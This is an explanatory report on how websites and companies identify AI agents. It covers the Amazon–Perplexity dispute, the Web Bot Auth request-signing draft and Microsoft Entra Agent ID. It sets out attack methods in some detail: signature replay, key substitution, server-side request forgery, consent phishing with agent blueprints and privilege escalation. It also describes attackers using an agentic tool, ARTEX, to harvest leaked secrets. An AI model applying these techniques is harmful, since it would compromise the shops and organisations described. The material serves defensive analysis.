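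In arguing for disclosure, Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines and respect their decisions about whether to take part. Amazon also objects in its letter that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them, and says it cannot manage the security risk from an agent it cannot identify. In August 2026 Amazon told the appeals court that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions, according to MLex (2026). The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, filed a brief in Amazon's support.

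Perplexity rejects the comparison with delivery apps. In its public reply, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), it argued that an assistant visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and so must be "indistinguishable from you". On this view, the agent is part of the customer's browser, and a shop has no more right to know about it than about a spell checker.

Perplexity also has a practical reason not to label its agent, because shops can use the label to refuse it. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* notes that Perplexity could become a shopping rival and that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me. But Amazon seems to follow its own rule. According to Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026), Amazon says that Buy for Me identifies itself on other brands' sites and lets those brands opt out.

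The courts have so far ruled on access, a narrower question than disclosure. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court reasoned Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The appeals court lifted the order in August because it saw the access as the customer's own.

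*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person". The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking statute could make customers criminals for using agents. They expressly declined to set general rules for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity was liable on other grounds.

The EFF, a digital-rights group that had backed Perplexity in court along with the browser maker Mozilla, called the ruling legally and technically correct. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting in McCarthy's article, is less certain about the policy. He worries that people could face legal trouble for everyday browsing if every site could set binding conditions of entry. But he accepts that site owners need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, and expects them to claim more than they need.

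After the appeals court refused in September to reconsider its ruling, Amazon turned from hacking law to contract law. In an amended complaint filed in the district court on 21 September 2026, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The appeals ruling settled only Amazon's request for a temporary order, so the lawsuit continues.

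A day earlier, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that customers had agreed to. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage.

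The August ruling might not extend to Muse. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but Muse runs its own browser in the cloud, so a court might find it harder to say that the customer alone accesses Amazon. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what each provider does to help its users, and sees no clear line yet for when the provider becomes responsible.

Amazon's security argument is a good reason for agents to declare themselves, but a weaker one for banning those that do. A shop that recognises an assistant can limit what it does and contact its operator when something goes wrong. If the shop uses the declaration only to turn the assistant away, operators will have a reason to hide, and their agents will add to the number of honest sessions that detectors wrongly flag. DataDome observes that hiding also has a drawback, because sites challenge or block agents that behave like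 hostile bots.

The shop can encourage assistants to identify themselves by giving those that do quicker access to product pages and fewer interruptions. Because impostors copy favoured names, the shop should offer this only to assistants that can prove who runs them.

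## Verifying a signed web request

A signed request gives a shop better evidence of an agent's identity than a name or network address does. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing a protocol called Web Bot Auth that gives automated visitors a shared way to sign requests. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its website, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the shop checks the signature. The agent can then move to a new machine without losing its identity, and an impostor on a neighbouring machine can't produce the signature.

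Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from February 2024 for signing selected parts of a web request. That standard doesn't specify which parts to sign or where the receiver finds the key. The current Web Bot Auth draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), specifies both. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

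### How an operator signs a request

1. The operator generates a pair of keys. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for operators, asks for Ed25519 keys, a common type with short signatures. The private key stays on the operator's servers.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain. Each entry holds a key and can also give the dates between which it is valid, which are 30 days apart in the draft's example. A separate setting, also in the example, lets visitors keep a copy of the file for 86,400 seconds, or one day.
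3. For each request, the agent's software decides which parts to sign. It must include the destination, either as a domain or as a full web address, and the location of the key directory.
4. The software writes those parts out as a short text, adds the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, and computes a signature over the whole text with the private key.
5. It attaches three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of a web request. `Signature-Agent` gives the location of the directory, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, and `Signature` holds the signature itself.

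The key's identifier is a thumbprint, a short code computed from the public key rather than chosen by the operator. The shop can therefore recompute it and confirm that it belongs to the key in the directory.

### A sample request

The draft includes a sample request for one page on a site called origin.example.com.

| Part of the request | Meaning | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /path/to/resource` | Asks to read a particular page | No |
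| `Host: origin.example.com` | Names the site that should receive the request | Yes |
| `Signature-Agent`, naming signer.example.com | Tells the site where to find the public key | Yes |
| `created=1700000000` | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023) | Yes |
| `expires=1700011111` | Expiry time, 11,111 seconds later (01:18:31 the next morning) | Yes |
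| `keyid="ba3e64=="` | Stands in for the key's thumbprint | Yes |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | Marks the signature as one made for this protocol | Yes |
| `Signature: sig=abc==` | Stands in for the signature itself | No, because it is the result |

If anyone changes a covered part of the request in transit, the signature no longer matches. The first row is the weak point of this sample. The signature covers the site but not the page, so it would also match a request for any other page on the same site.

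The user-agent string doesn't appear in the sample, and the protocol doesn't require an agent to sign it. A request could therefore carry the shopping assistant's name and a valid signature from someone else. The shop has to identify the visitor by the directory's location and ignore the name.

### How the shop checks the signature

The shop's server first reads the three headers and discards a signature that has expired or has the wrong tag. It then checks whether it has already saved a key with the right thumbprint from the stated directory. If it hasn't, it downloads the directory. Finally, it writes out the parts of the request that the signature covers, as they arrived, and uses the public key to test the signature against that text.

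Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is verified if everything matches, and invalid if the signature, the key or the times fail. It is unverified if the shop couldn't get enough information to decide, perhaps because the operator's directory was offline. They advise sites to treat an unverified request as one signal among others. If the shop counted it as invalid, an outage at the assistant's operator would lock out all the operator's customers.

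The shop can also leave the work to a company such as Cloudflare that already handles its traffic. Such a company can download each directory once for thousands of sites. If the shop also wants to check the signature itself, the company must pass on the signed parts of the request unchanged.

Downloading an unfamiliar directory takes time. For requests that need a fast answer, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests responding first, checking the signature afterwards and applying any penalty to the visitor's later requests. This is reasonable for product pages, but a shop that did this for payments might discover a bad signature only after sending the goods.

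### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the matching public key was in the directory when the shop fetched it. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone has authorised the request.

The first of these limits exists because anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and sign requests correctly. An impostor could choose a domain that differs from the assistant's by one letter. To detect this, the shop would need to know already which domain belongs to the assistant's operator, or get that information from a list it trusts.

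A directory at the fixed path is at least under the domain owner's control, because web standards reserve that path. The draft also lets operators publish keys at other locations on a domain. On a service where customers host their own pages, a key at one of those locations shows only that the signer controls that page.

One signing key can also cover too many companies' agents. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, which runs web browsers for other companies' agents, signs with its own key, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. The signature identifies Amazon, whichever company's agent is using the browser. If one agent misbehaves, a site that blocks the key blocks all of them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers.

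Many people may share one company's agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a newer addition, a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind such an agent without blocking the others.

The table shows how the check would work out for the shop. It assumes that the shop knows the real assistant's domain.

| Visitor | Result | What the shop can do |
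|---|---|---|
| Real assistant, on a machine added last week | Verified | Give it the assistant's usual privileges |
| Impostor that copies the name but doesn't sign | No signature | Give it no privileges for the name |
| Impostor that signs from a similar-looking domain | Verified for that domain | Treat it as an unknown operator |
| Real assistant, directed by a thief with a stolen password | Verified | Check the customer's consent separately |
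| Real assistant, with its directory offline and no stored key | Unverified | Fall back on the address check |

The first row shows the clearest gain, because an outdated address list would have refused this visitor. The fourth row shows no improvement.

### Replay

The signature covers only the destination domain, so replay works when a site assumes that the signer intended the specific request it received. Anyone who copied the sample request's headers could attach them to a request for a different page on that site, or to an order form, and the signature would remain valid until it expired. The copied headers would not work at any other site.

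Encryption hides the headers from eavesdroppers on the network. But a company that relays traffic for the shop can read them, and so can anyone with access to a log that records them. A replay usually shows up as the same signature arriving more than once, perhaps from different addresses. A repeated signature doesn't prove a replay, because some honest agents reuse a signature to save time.

An agent can prevent most of this by signing more of the request. It can sign the method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form, along with the page requested and any search terms. To protect the contents of a form, such as a delivery address, it has to add a digest, a short code computed from the contents, and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave all this optional. They argue that most automated requests only read pages, and that a compulsory digest would make agents hold each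 form in memory before sending it.

OpenAI signs more parts of a request than the minimum. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a request from August 2025 whose signature covers the method, the page, the domain and the directory's location. Someone who copied the signature could repeat that request but couldn't use it for a different page.

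A shorter signature lifetime also limits replay, but practice varies. Fingerprint, a company that identifies devices and bots for websites, recommends one hour. Cloudflare tells operators in its guide that a minute is often enough, although the sample signature there is valid for an hour.

| Signature | Lifetime in seconds | Time available for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Longest lifetime the draft recommends | 86,400 | 24 hours |
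| The draft's sample request | 11,111 | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| OpenAI's request from August 2025 | 3,600 | 1 hour |
| Fingerprint's recommendation | 3,600 | 1 hour |
| Cloudflare's advice | About 60 | About 1 minute |

The sample signature stays valid about 185 times as long as one that follows Cloudflare's advice. If the lifetime is too short, a slow connection or a wrong clock would make legitimate requests expire before they arrive. But even a minute is long enough for a program to send thousands of copies of a signed request.

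To stop copies altogether, the agent can include a nonce, a random value it uses only once, and the shop can refuse any nonce it has seen before. The shop has to remember each nonce until the signature expires and share the record across all its servers. If the shop receives 100 signed requests a second, it must remember about 6,000 nonces when signatures last a minute and 1.1 million when they last 11,111 seconds. According to Rijo, Cloudflare prefers short lifetimes because it does not check for repeated nonces.

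The shop could save work by checking one signature and then giving the agent a session token for its later requests, but this brings back the risk of theft that comes with bearer tokens. Meunier and Major advise that the session should expire no later than the signature and allow no more than the signature covered.

The shop could sensibly accept a signature that covers only the domain when an agent reads product pages, and require one that covers the method, page and contents before taking an order. The protocol lets a site ask an agent for a new signature that covers the parts the site wants.

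### Looking up a key without its owner

A shop that stores keys by thumbprint alone can attribute a request to the wrong operator, because it treats a key it has seen before as belonging to whichever directory the current request names. An impostor whose own key is already stored can sign a request that names the real assistant's directory. The signature matches the impostor's key, so the shop records a verified visit from the assistant.

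The assistant's operator can't notice or stop this, because the shop never downloads the assistant's directory. The shop can find evidence in its own records, where requests under the assistant's domain carry a thumbprint that the assistant has never published. The shop can prevent this by storing each key with the location it came from and accepting only that combination, as Meunier and Major require.

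Jonathan Hoyland raised a related worry at an IETF meeting in November 2025, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025), that anyone can publish someone else's public key on their own site. That person can't sign anything without the private key, but might try to register with a verification service as the key's owner. An operator can guard against this by signing the directory with each key in it. The signature covers the domain, so it fails if someone serves the same file from another domain. Cloudflare requires these signatures when operators register, but the draft only recommends them.

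### Fetching a directory that a stranger chose

When the shop receives a signature from an unknown agent, its server downloads a file from a location the agent chose. This creates a risk called server-side request forgery. The shop's internal systems may trust its web server, so a hostile agent could make the server contact an internal machine that the agent can't reach directly. The agent could also tie up the shop's resources by pointing the server to an enormous file or a very slow site.

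Web servers rarely have reason to contact internal addresses at a visitor's request, so attempts should stand out in outgoing connection logs. Meunier and Major recommend refusing to connect to internal addresses, limiting the key file's size and the number of keys in it, and setting a time limit for the download. Sites must also refuse redirects, which could lead from a harmless address to a forbidden one.

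A shop that deals with only a few known assistants can avoid most of the risk by downloading their directories on its own schedule and treating signatures from any other directory as unverified.

### Stolen keys and stored directories

A thief who obtains an operator's private key can sign any number of requests, and every signature will pass verification. The operator can remove the stolen key from its directory, but the protocol has no way to revoke it immediately, so each site will keep accepting the key until it next downloads the directory.

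Suppose the shop downloads the assistant's directory at 9:00 on Monday and may keep it for 86,400 seconds (24 hours). The operator discovers the theft and removes the key from the directory at 9:05. The shop keeps accepting the stolen key until 9:00 on Tuesday. With a one-hour limit, the shop would have stopped by 10:00 on Monday, but every site that checks the assistant's signatures would download the directory up to 24 times as often.

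The delay may be longer if the shop can't reach the directory on Tuesday morning. Meunier and Major tell sites to keep stored keys when a download fails, since an outage would otherwise cancel an operator's keys everywhere at once. They don't limit how long a site may use its old copy after that.

They also describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that acts faster than removing the key. This seems right if someone has copied a signature, but not if someone has stolen the key, because the thief can produce a new signature when the last one expires. In the meantime, the shop's best chance of noticing the theft is probably to spot requests from unfamiliar addresses. It could also download the directory again before accepting a large order.

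Replacing a key routinely is easier. The operator adds the new key to the directory before using it, leaves the old one there until it expires, and then removes it. The shop doesn't have to change its rules, because it identifies the agent by the directory's location rather than by the key.

### From Cloudflare's proposal to an IETF draft

Cloudflare publicly proposed the protocol on 15 May 2025, arguing that sites should stop using network addresses to identify bots. The technical work had begun earlier, and Meunier (2025) had revised a first draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* by 15 April.

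Cloudflare started using the protocol before the IETF had agreed to work on it. On 1 July 2025 the company began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme and launched a trial in which sites charge crawlers for access. Rijo writes that a site has to know which crawler is asking before it can charge. In August Cloudflare added a category for agents that end users direct. Lee distinguishes these agents from bots that only their owners direct in *The age of agents*.

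The IETF approved a working group on 23 October 2025. At the group's meeting in Montreal less than two weeks later, several participants asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs skipped the detailed presentations to go back to that question. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said that they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

Brian Campbell suggested at the same meeting that mutual TLS would add less overhead. With this older method, the agent proves that it holds a key once, when it sets up the encrypted connection, instead of signing every request. Meunier and Major sign individual requests because a signature can stay with a request as it passes through the companies that relay traffic between the agent and the shop. An encrypted connection ends at the first of those companies, so the shop would have to trust that company to report the result correctly.

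Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, later set out what sites might want from such a protocol and which uses were in dispute. The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group has taken over the text and will develop it, but the draft is not yet a finished standard. No newer version appears to have come out, and the current one expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it.

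The draft requires agents to label the directory's location, so that a request can carry several signatures without confusion. The guide from Cloudflare, the draft's most prominent user, calls for an older form without the label and warns that the newer form will fail. An agent that followed the adopted draft exactly would fail Cloudflare's check, unless Cloudflare has updated its software but not its guide. Sites can avoid the problem by accepting both forms, as the draft allows.

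### Who signs

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's AgentCore Browser sign their requests. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* also lists two smaller companies whose agents or browsers do this. Browserbase runs browsers for agents, and Manus makes a general-purpose agent. The same source lists Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud division and Akamai among the companies that can check signatures for websites. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on the same signing method.

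Google now signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, its name for agents that act when a user asks them to, and those signatures come from agent.bot.goog. Google introduced Google-Agent in its documentation on 20 March 2026, and its *Changelog* shows that instructions for checking signatures followed on 4 May.

Meta began signing some requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) relies on a post by Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who saw signatures from a Meta crawler and from Muse, the assistant that Amazon had started blocking three weeks earlier. Segura gave no figures but called the number of signed requests relatively small. He concluded that sites still need to recognise the rest by their browser fingerprints, a kind of detection that DataDome sells. However, Meta's own documentation gave sites no reason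 to expect signatures, since it described only address checks at the end of October.

Google also advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings, and to use signatures in addition. It notes that the draft may change and that sites have spent decades building systems and policies around the older checks. Shops have a more immediate reason to keep those checks, because a shop that accepted only signed requests would turn away every genuine Google agent whose request was unsigned.

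### Cloudflare's power as a gatekeeper

Critics of the protocol worry more about who will decide which signatures count than about the cryptography. Cloudflare wrote the original proposal, checks signatures for the sites on its network and asks operators to register with it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to prove its identity, obey each site's crawling rules and keep its request rate reasonable. An operator that Cloudflare rejects could sign every request correctly and still go unrecognised on much of the web.

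Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls signing "the right primitive" but objects that the current form mainly suits Cloudflare's customers. It asks for a neutral agent directory and for replay protection that doesn't depend on any one network.

The draft partly answers this objection because it lets any site download an operator's directory and check a signature without a Cloudflare account or a prior arrangement with the operator. Cloudflare has also proposed a format for lists of key directories. Anyone can maintain such a list, so a shop could use one from an industry association or write its own.

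But sites benefit from being able to check signatures independently only if they do so. Companies that relay traffic currently do most of the checking, according to Rijo, and a small shop is unlikely to replace their judgement with its own. The protocol gives these companies a more precise way to sort visitors, though it isn't the reason checking is concentrated among them.

Signed requests could hurt or help new and small operators. Daniel Gillmor feared at the Montreal meeting that the overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Nottingham explains that if sites come to expect authentication from every bot, new bots become harder to introduce, but also points out that the existing system favours large operators. A small operator that rents cloud machines loses its reputation whenever its addresses change, and may suffer for what another tenant did at the same address.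 With a signature, it could carry a good reputation from one machine to the next, though it would still have to earn that reputation first.

### Anonymous visitors

Eric Rescorla argued in Montreal that sites should protect themselves against heavy traffic without telling one bot from another, because anonymous browsing is worth preserving. Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation that wants its bot to see the same prices as an anonymous person. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could block it or show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling.

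Meunier and Major reply that signing is voluntary and that their protocol is the wrong choice for operators who don't want to identify their agents. They also advise operators against using keys that belong to individual people, since sites could use those keys to track them. Their reply is adequate only while sites admit unsigned visitors. If most sites stopped doing so, Consumer Reports would have to identify its bot or keep it off those sites.

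*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that would let a bot prove it is acceptable without revealing which bot it is. An organisation called an anchor first vets the bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and gives the bot a signed endorsement. The bot then proves to a site that it holds an endorsement from that anchor, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. In return, it receives a credential valid for a limited number of requests.

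The proof includes a code that stays the same for one bot at one site during a set period. The site can use the code to refuse a bot that comes back for a second allowance, but not to link the bot to its visits to other sites.

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that if bots were anonymous, a site could not block or favour a particular one or audit its behaviour, and would find it harder to detect attempts to use stolen passwords. The shop might accept anonymous credentials for reading product pages, where it is mainly concerned with the volume of requests. At the sign-in page, a signature traceable to an operator is more useful because the shop needs to know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

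The proposals are not necessarily rivals. Meunier also co-authored the system that Rescorla and Barnes base theirs on, and the IETF (2026) agenda for the working group's July meeting gave each proposal 40 minutes. The anonymous version is at a much earlier stage and, by its authors' account, has not yet had significant security analysis.

### Visitors without a signature

Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing from a missing signature, because an unsigned visitor might be a person, an honest agent that doesn't support the protocol, or a thief. They let each site decide what to do, and say that the draft gives no grounds for treating unsigned visitors differently.

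In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends the stricter rule "No signature, no entry" for software that declares itself to be an agent. Loosemore recognises that other agents will arrive through the customer's ordinary browser with no evidence, and recommends spending limits and fresh confirmation for anything important they try to do.

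Loosemore's rule is premature for operators that sign only some of their requests, because sites that followed it would refuse many of Google's and Meta's genuine agents. It also gives the operators of unsigned agents a reason to present them as ordinary browsers.

Alissa Cooper asked in Montreal whether sites care about a bot's identity itself or only use it as a poor substitute for judging its behaviour. Reyzelman (2026) similarly argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who sent a request doesn't settle whether to allow it. A signature can still help the shop judge behaviour by linking today's requests to the same operator's conduct last month. An operator with a bad record can switch to a new domain, so this helps only if the shop gives unknown domains no special privileges.

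If the shop follows Google's advice, it will accept either a valid signature or a matching address as evidence of who runs an agent. This lets the shop recognize the real assistant at a new address, but it does little to keep impostors out, because they need to pass only the easier check. The shop gets the full protection of signatures once an operator signs all its requests. It can then stop attributing unsigned requests to that operator and use the address list to help detect a stolen key.

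## Giving agents accounts in a company's identity system

A shop has much more control over its own agents than over outside ones. Suppose it starts using a refund agent, which reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and refunds small sums. The agent has to sign in to the shop's order and payment systems, so the shop must choose an account for it. That choice affects what the shop can later find out about the agent's actions and how easily it can stop them.

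### A borrowed login, a shared account or a separate one

The agent could log in as the employee who previously handled refunds, share a service account with the shop's other programs, or have its own account.

| Account | What the audit log shows | What the agent can do | What happens when the shop removes its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's login | The employee acted | Everything the employee can do | The employee loses access too |
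| A shared service account | One of several programs acted | Everything that any of them needs to do | All of them stop |
| Its own account | This agent acted | What the shop has allowed this agent | Only this agent stops |

Letting an agent use an employee's login requires no setup, but it makes the log less useful as evidence of what either of them did. If a refund goes to the wrong person, the shop can't tell whether the employee or the agent sent it, and a dishonest employee can blame the agent. The agent may also stop working when the employee changes her password or leaves.

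A shared account tends to gain permissions over time. If the refund agent has to make payments and a stock agent has to change prices, the account must allow both, so an attacker who takes over the stock agent can also make payments.

Separate accounts avoid these problems, but someone has to create each one, choose its permissions and close it when the job ends. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) recommends that every agent have an expiry date and a sponsor, a person responsible for it.

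### The four objects in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Companies use Microsoft Entra ID to manage accounts for their staff and software. Each organisation has its own area, called a tenant. A software company offering an application to many organisations registers it once, in its own tenant. Every organisation that accepts the application then gets a local account for it, called a service principal.

Entra Agent ID adapts this arrangement to agents. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026), the work of a company that sells security monitoring, describes four objects, each a special type of something that Entra already had:

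- A blueprint is the template for a family of agents. It is a type of application registration, and it holds the family's name, settings and credentials.
- A blueprint principal is the blueprint's local account in one tenant, and it creates the agents there.
- An agent identity is the account that one agent works under. It is a type of service principal, with its own permissions. A blueprint can have up to 250 of them in each tenant.
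- An agent user is an optional user account for an agent that needs a mailbox or has to join a Teams channel, which a service principal can't do.

The shop might create a blueprint for customer service, with one agent identity for refunds and another for questions about deliveries. It would also give the refund agent an agent user, because customers email their complaints. The log would show the two agents separately, and only the refund agent could make payments.

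An agent can receive a permission directly or inherit it from its blueprint. Compass Security, which tested the system in May 2026, found that an agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows it to be inherited and an administrator has approved it for the blueprint principal. Inheritance saves administrators from approving the same basic permissions for every new agent. But inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity, so anyone who looks only there will underestimate what the agent can do.

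Microsoft bars agents from some powerful roles, including Global Administrator, which controls a whole tenant. It also blocks certain individual permissions, but the list has gaps. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Entra blocked 97. It rated six of the allowed permissions as dangerous. One of them let an agent give the Global Administrator role to somebody else, even though the agent could not hold that role itself.

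### One credential for a whole family of agents

An agent identity has no password or key of its own. Microsoft describes it as an account that the blueprint has authority to impersonate. When the refund agent starts work, its software proves to Entra that it holds the blueprint's credential and names the agent it will act as. Entra then issues a token for that agent. Anyone else who holds the credential can also get a token for the refund agent or the delivery agent.

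The credential also works in other organisations. If the shop accepts a software company's blueprint, the blueprint principal and the agents in the shop's tenant have no credentials of their own. Entra relies on the credential that the software company keeps in its own tenant, which the shop cannot inspect or cancel.

Datadog demonstrated the risk with a fictional company that publishes a blueprint in its main tenant and uses it to create an agent in a subsidiary's tenant. In the scenario, an attacker has taken over the account of someone who manages agents in the main tenant. The tenants are otherwise unconnected, but the subsidiary's approval of the blueprint is enough to let the attacker in. Datadog had given the agent a high-risk permission, and the attack ended with the subsidiary's tenant fully compromised.

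Entra doesn't store credentials on individual agents, so an intruder can't hide an extra password on one account among hundreds. Defenders only have to check one place per family of agents.

The drawback is that the agents' accounts are less separate than they look. A thief with the blueprint's credential can act as the refund agent, and the thief's actions will be logged under that agent's name. Microsoft lets administrators disable either a single agent or a whole blueprint. Disabling only the refund agent would not stop this thief, who could still act as another agent. The thief could also create a new one, because a blueprint principal can always create agents, as Compass Security found.

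Suppose a software company supplies customer-service agents to 40 shops from one blueprint, and each shop has 25 of them. One stolen credential would give a thief access to 1,000 agent identities, as well as any agent users that belong to them. With 250 agents in each shop, the most that Entra allows, the total would be 10,000 identities. If the company had supplied an ordinary application instead, the same theft would give access to 40 accounts, one in each shop.

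These counts exaggerate the difference in harm if the 25 agents only split the permissions one application would have had. Datadog is concerned that the total permissions grow, because companies keep creating agents for new tasks and giving them the permissions those tasks require.

### Silverfort's test of the Agent ID Administrator role

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role so that companies could let someone manage agents' accounts without giving that person control of other accounts. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) describes a test of that limit. Silverfort, which sells identity security products, gave a test user this role and no other. The user then tried to become an owner of service principals unrelated to agents.

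Entra allowed it, and as an owner, the user could add a new credential to an application's account and sign in as that application, with all its permissions. In the recorded demonstration, the application held the Global Administrator role, so someone whose job was to manage agents gained control of the whole tenant.

Silverfort thinks the flaw arose because agent identities are a type of service principal. Permission to change the owners of agents' accounts seems to have covered every service principal because Entra did not check the type strictly enough. Silverfort tried to change the owner of an application registration in the same way and failed, which fits this explanation.

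Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March, finished fixing it everywhere by 9 April, and paid Silverfort a bounty. Entra now rejects these ownership changes. Microsoft also promised to correct its administration pages, which did not mark the role as privileged even though the documentation did. A company that relied on those pages could have assigned the role too freely.

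Silverfort describes no real attack that used the flaw, and few of its customers had assigned the role. But about 99% of all its customers had at least one privileged service principal that an attacker could have taken over. Slightly more than half already used agent identities, and almost half of those customers had more than 100, so many companies would soon have needed someone to manage these identities.

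### Approving an attacker's blueprint

Consent phishing is an established trick in which an attacker persuades someone to approve a malicious application. *BluePhishing* (2026), from the security company Proofpoint, extends it to agents. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, that Proofpoint's researchers prepared a blueprint in their own tenant and used a link that opens Microsoft's real approval page. Once an administrator had approved the blueprint, the researchers could create agents inside the administrator's tenant. In the experiment, these agents could read information about the organisation's users and groups.

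The attacker doesn't need anyone's password, so requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in gives no protection. Changing the administrator's password afterwards would not remove the agents, because they depend on the credential of the attacker's blueprint.

Every identity check works correctly in this attack. The page is Microsoft's, the administrator is a real administrator, and Entra correctly records whose blueprint it is. The administrator wrongly assumes that a request on a genuine Microsoft page must come from a trustworthy company. The blueprint's name is no help, because its publisher chooses it, just as web visitors choose their user-agent strings. The permissions listed as required are more informative, and Microsoft says administrators can see them before approving the blueprint.

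The damage depends on who approves the request and which permissions it covers. An ordinary employee can pass on only the access he already has, whereas an administrator can approve the request for the whole organisation. Compass Security had demonstrated a more damaging version in May, in which the blueprint requested permission to change the organisation's existing applications. The resulting agent could take over those applications by adding credentials to them.

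In such an attack, the attacker's blueprint principal and agents appear in the victim's tenant, but the agents' permissions are harder to see. Proofpoint found that inherited permissions to act for users did not show up in Entra. Approval also automatically grants the right to create more agents, and administrators can't withdraw that right separately.

Proofpoint warned Microsoft before publishing the details. Antipov reports no reply from Microsoft and no evidence that attackers have used the technique. A complete fix would be harder than the fix for the flaw Silverfort found, because companies have to approve outside blueprints to use other companies' agents. Microsoft could still help by showing inherited permissions and letting administrators withdraw the right to create agents.

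Antipov also notes that Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026. This could add to the risk from within a company. Compass Security found that a blueprint's owner can add credentials to it, so every employee who owns one is another target for an attacker who wants to control its agents.

### Secrets that attackers found in public code

Attackers have used a simpler method against ordinary applications. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for application secrets, the password-like strings that programs use to sign in. Programmers sometimes publish these secrets by accident. The agents used the valid ones to enter the affected organisations' tenants.

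These findings come from observing real attacks. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the searches began in August. The agents stole stored passwords, storage keys and keys for AI services, and in one case data was stolen five minutes after the search. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) adds that, from 28 October, stolen but still valid credentials were used from a single network address to sign in to more tenants.

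Five minutes is too short for most companies to notice a leaked secret and react. An attacker may already have a copy by the time the company deletes the secret from the public code, so the company also has to cancel it and check what anyone has done with it.

Microsoft had no flaw in Entra to patch here, because the secrets Entra accepted were genuine. The attackers' tool, ARTEX, plans and carries out attacks with little human help. It appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to break into a South Korean finance company. According to Zorz, ARTEX's author denied any involvement and withdrew the code from public view, but other users had already copied it more than 12,000 times.

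A related campaign used stolen application credentials. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blames a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and considers aligned with the Chinese state, for an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT companies. Zorz writes that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, though this figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed five other groups that had used the ARTEX tool.

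The attackers in these cases used their own agents and the stolen credentials of ordinary applications, so the attacks are not evidence that anyone has attacked agent blueprints. But a blueprint can use the same kind of secret, and a programmer can publish it just as easily. For now, the attacks make exposed blueprint secrets look like a more pressing risk than BluePhishing.

### Listing the agents and dividing them among blueprints

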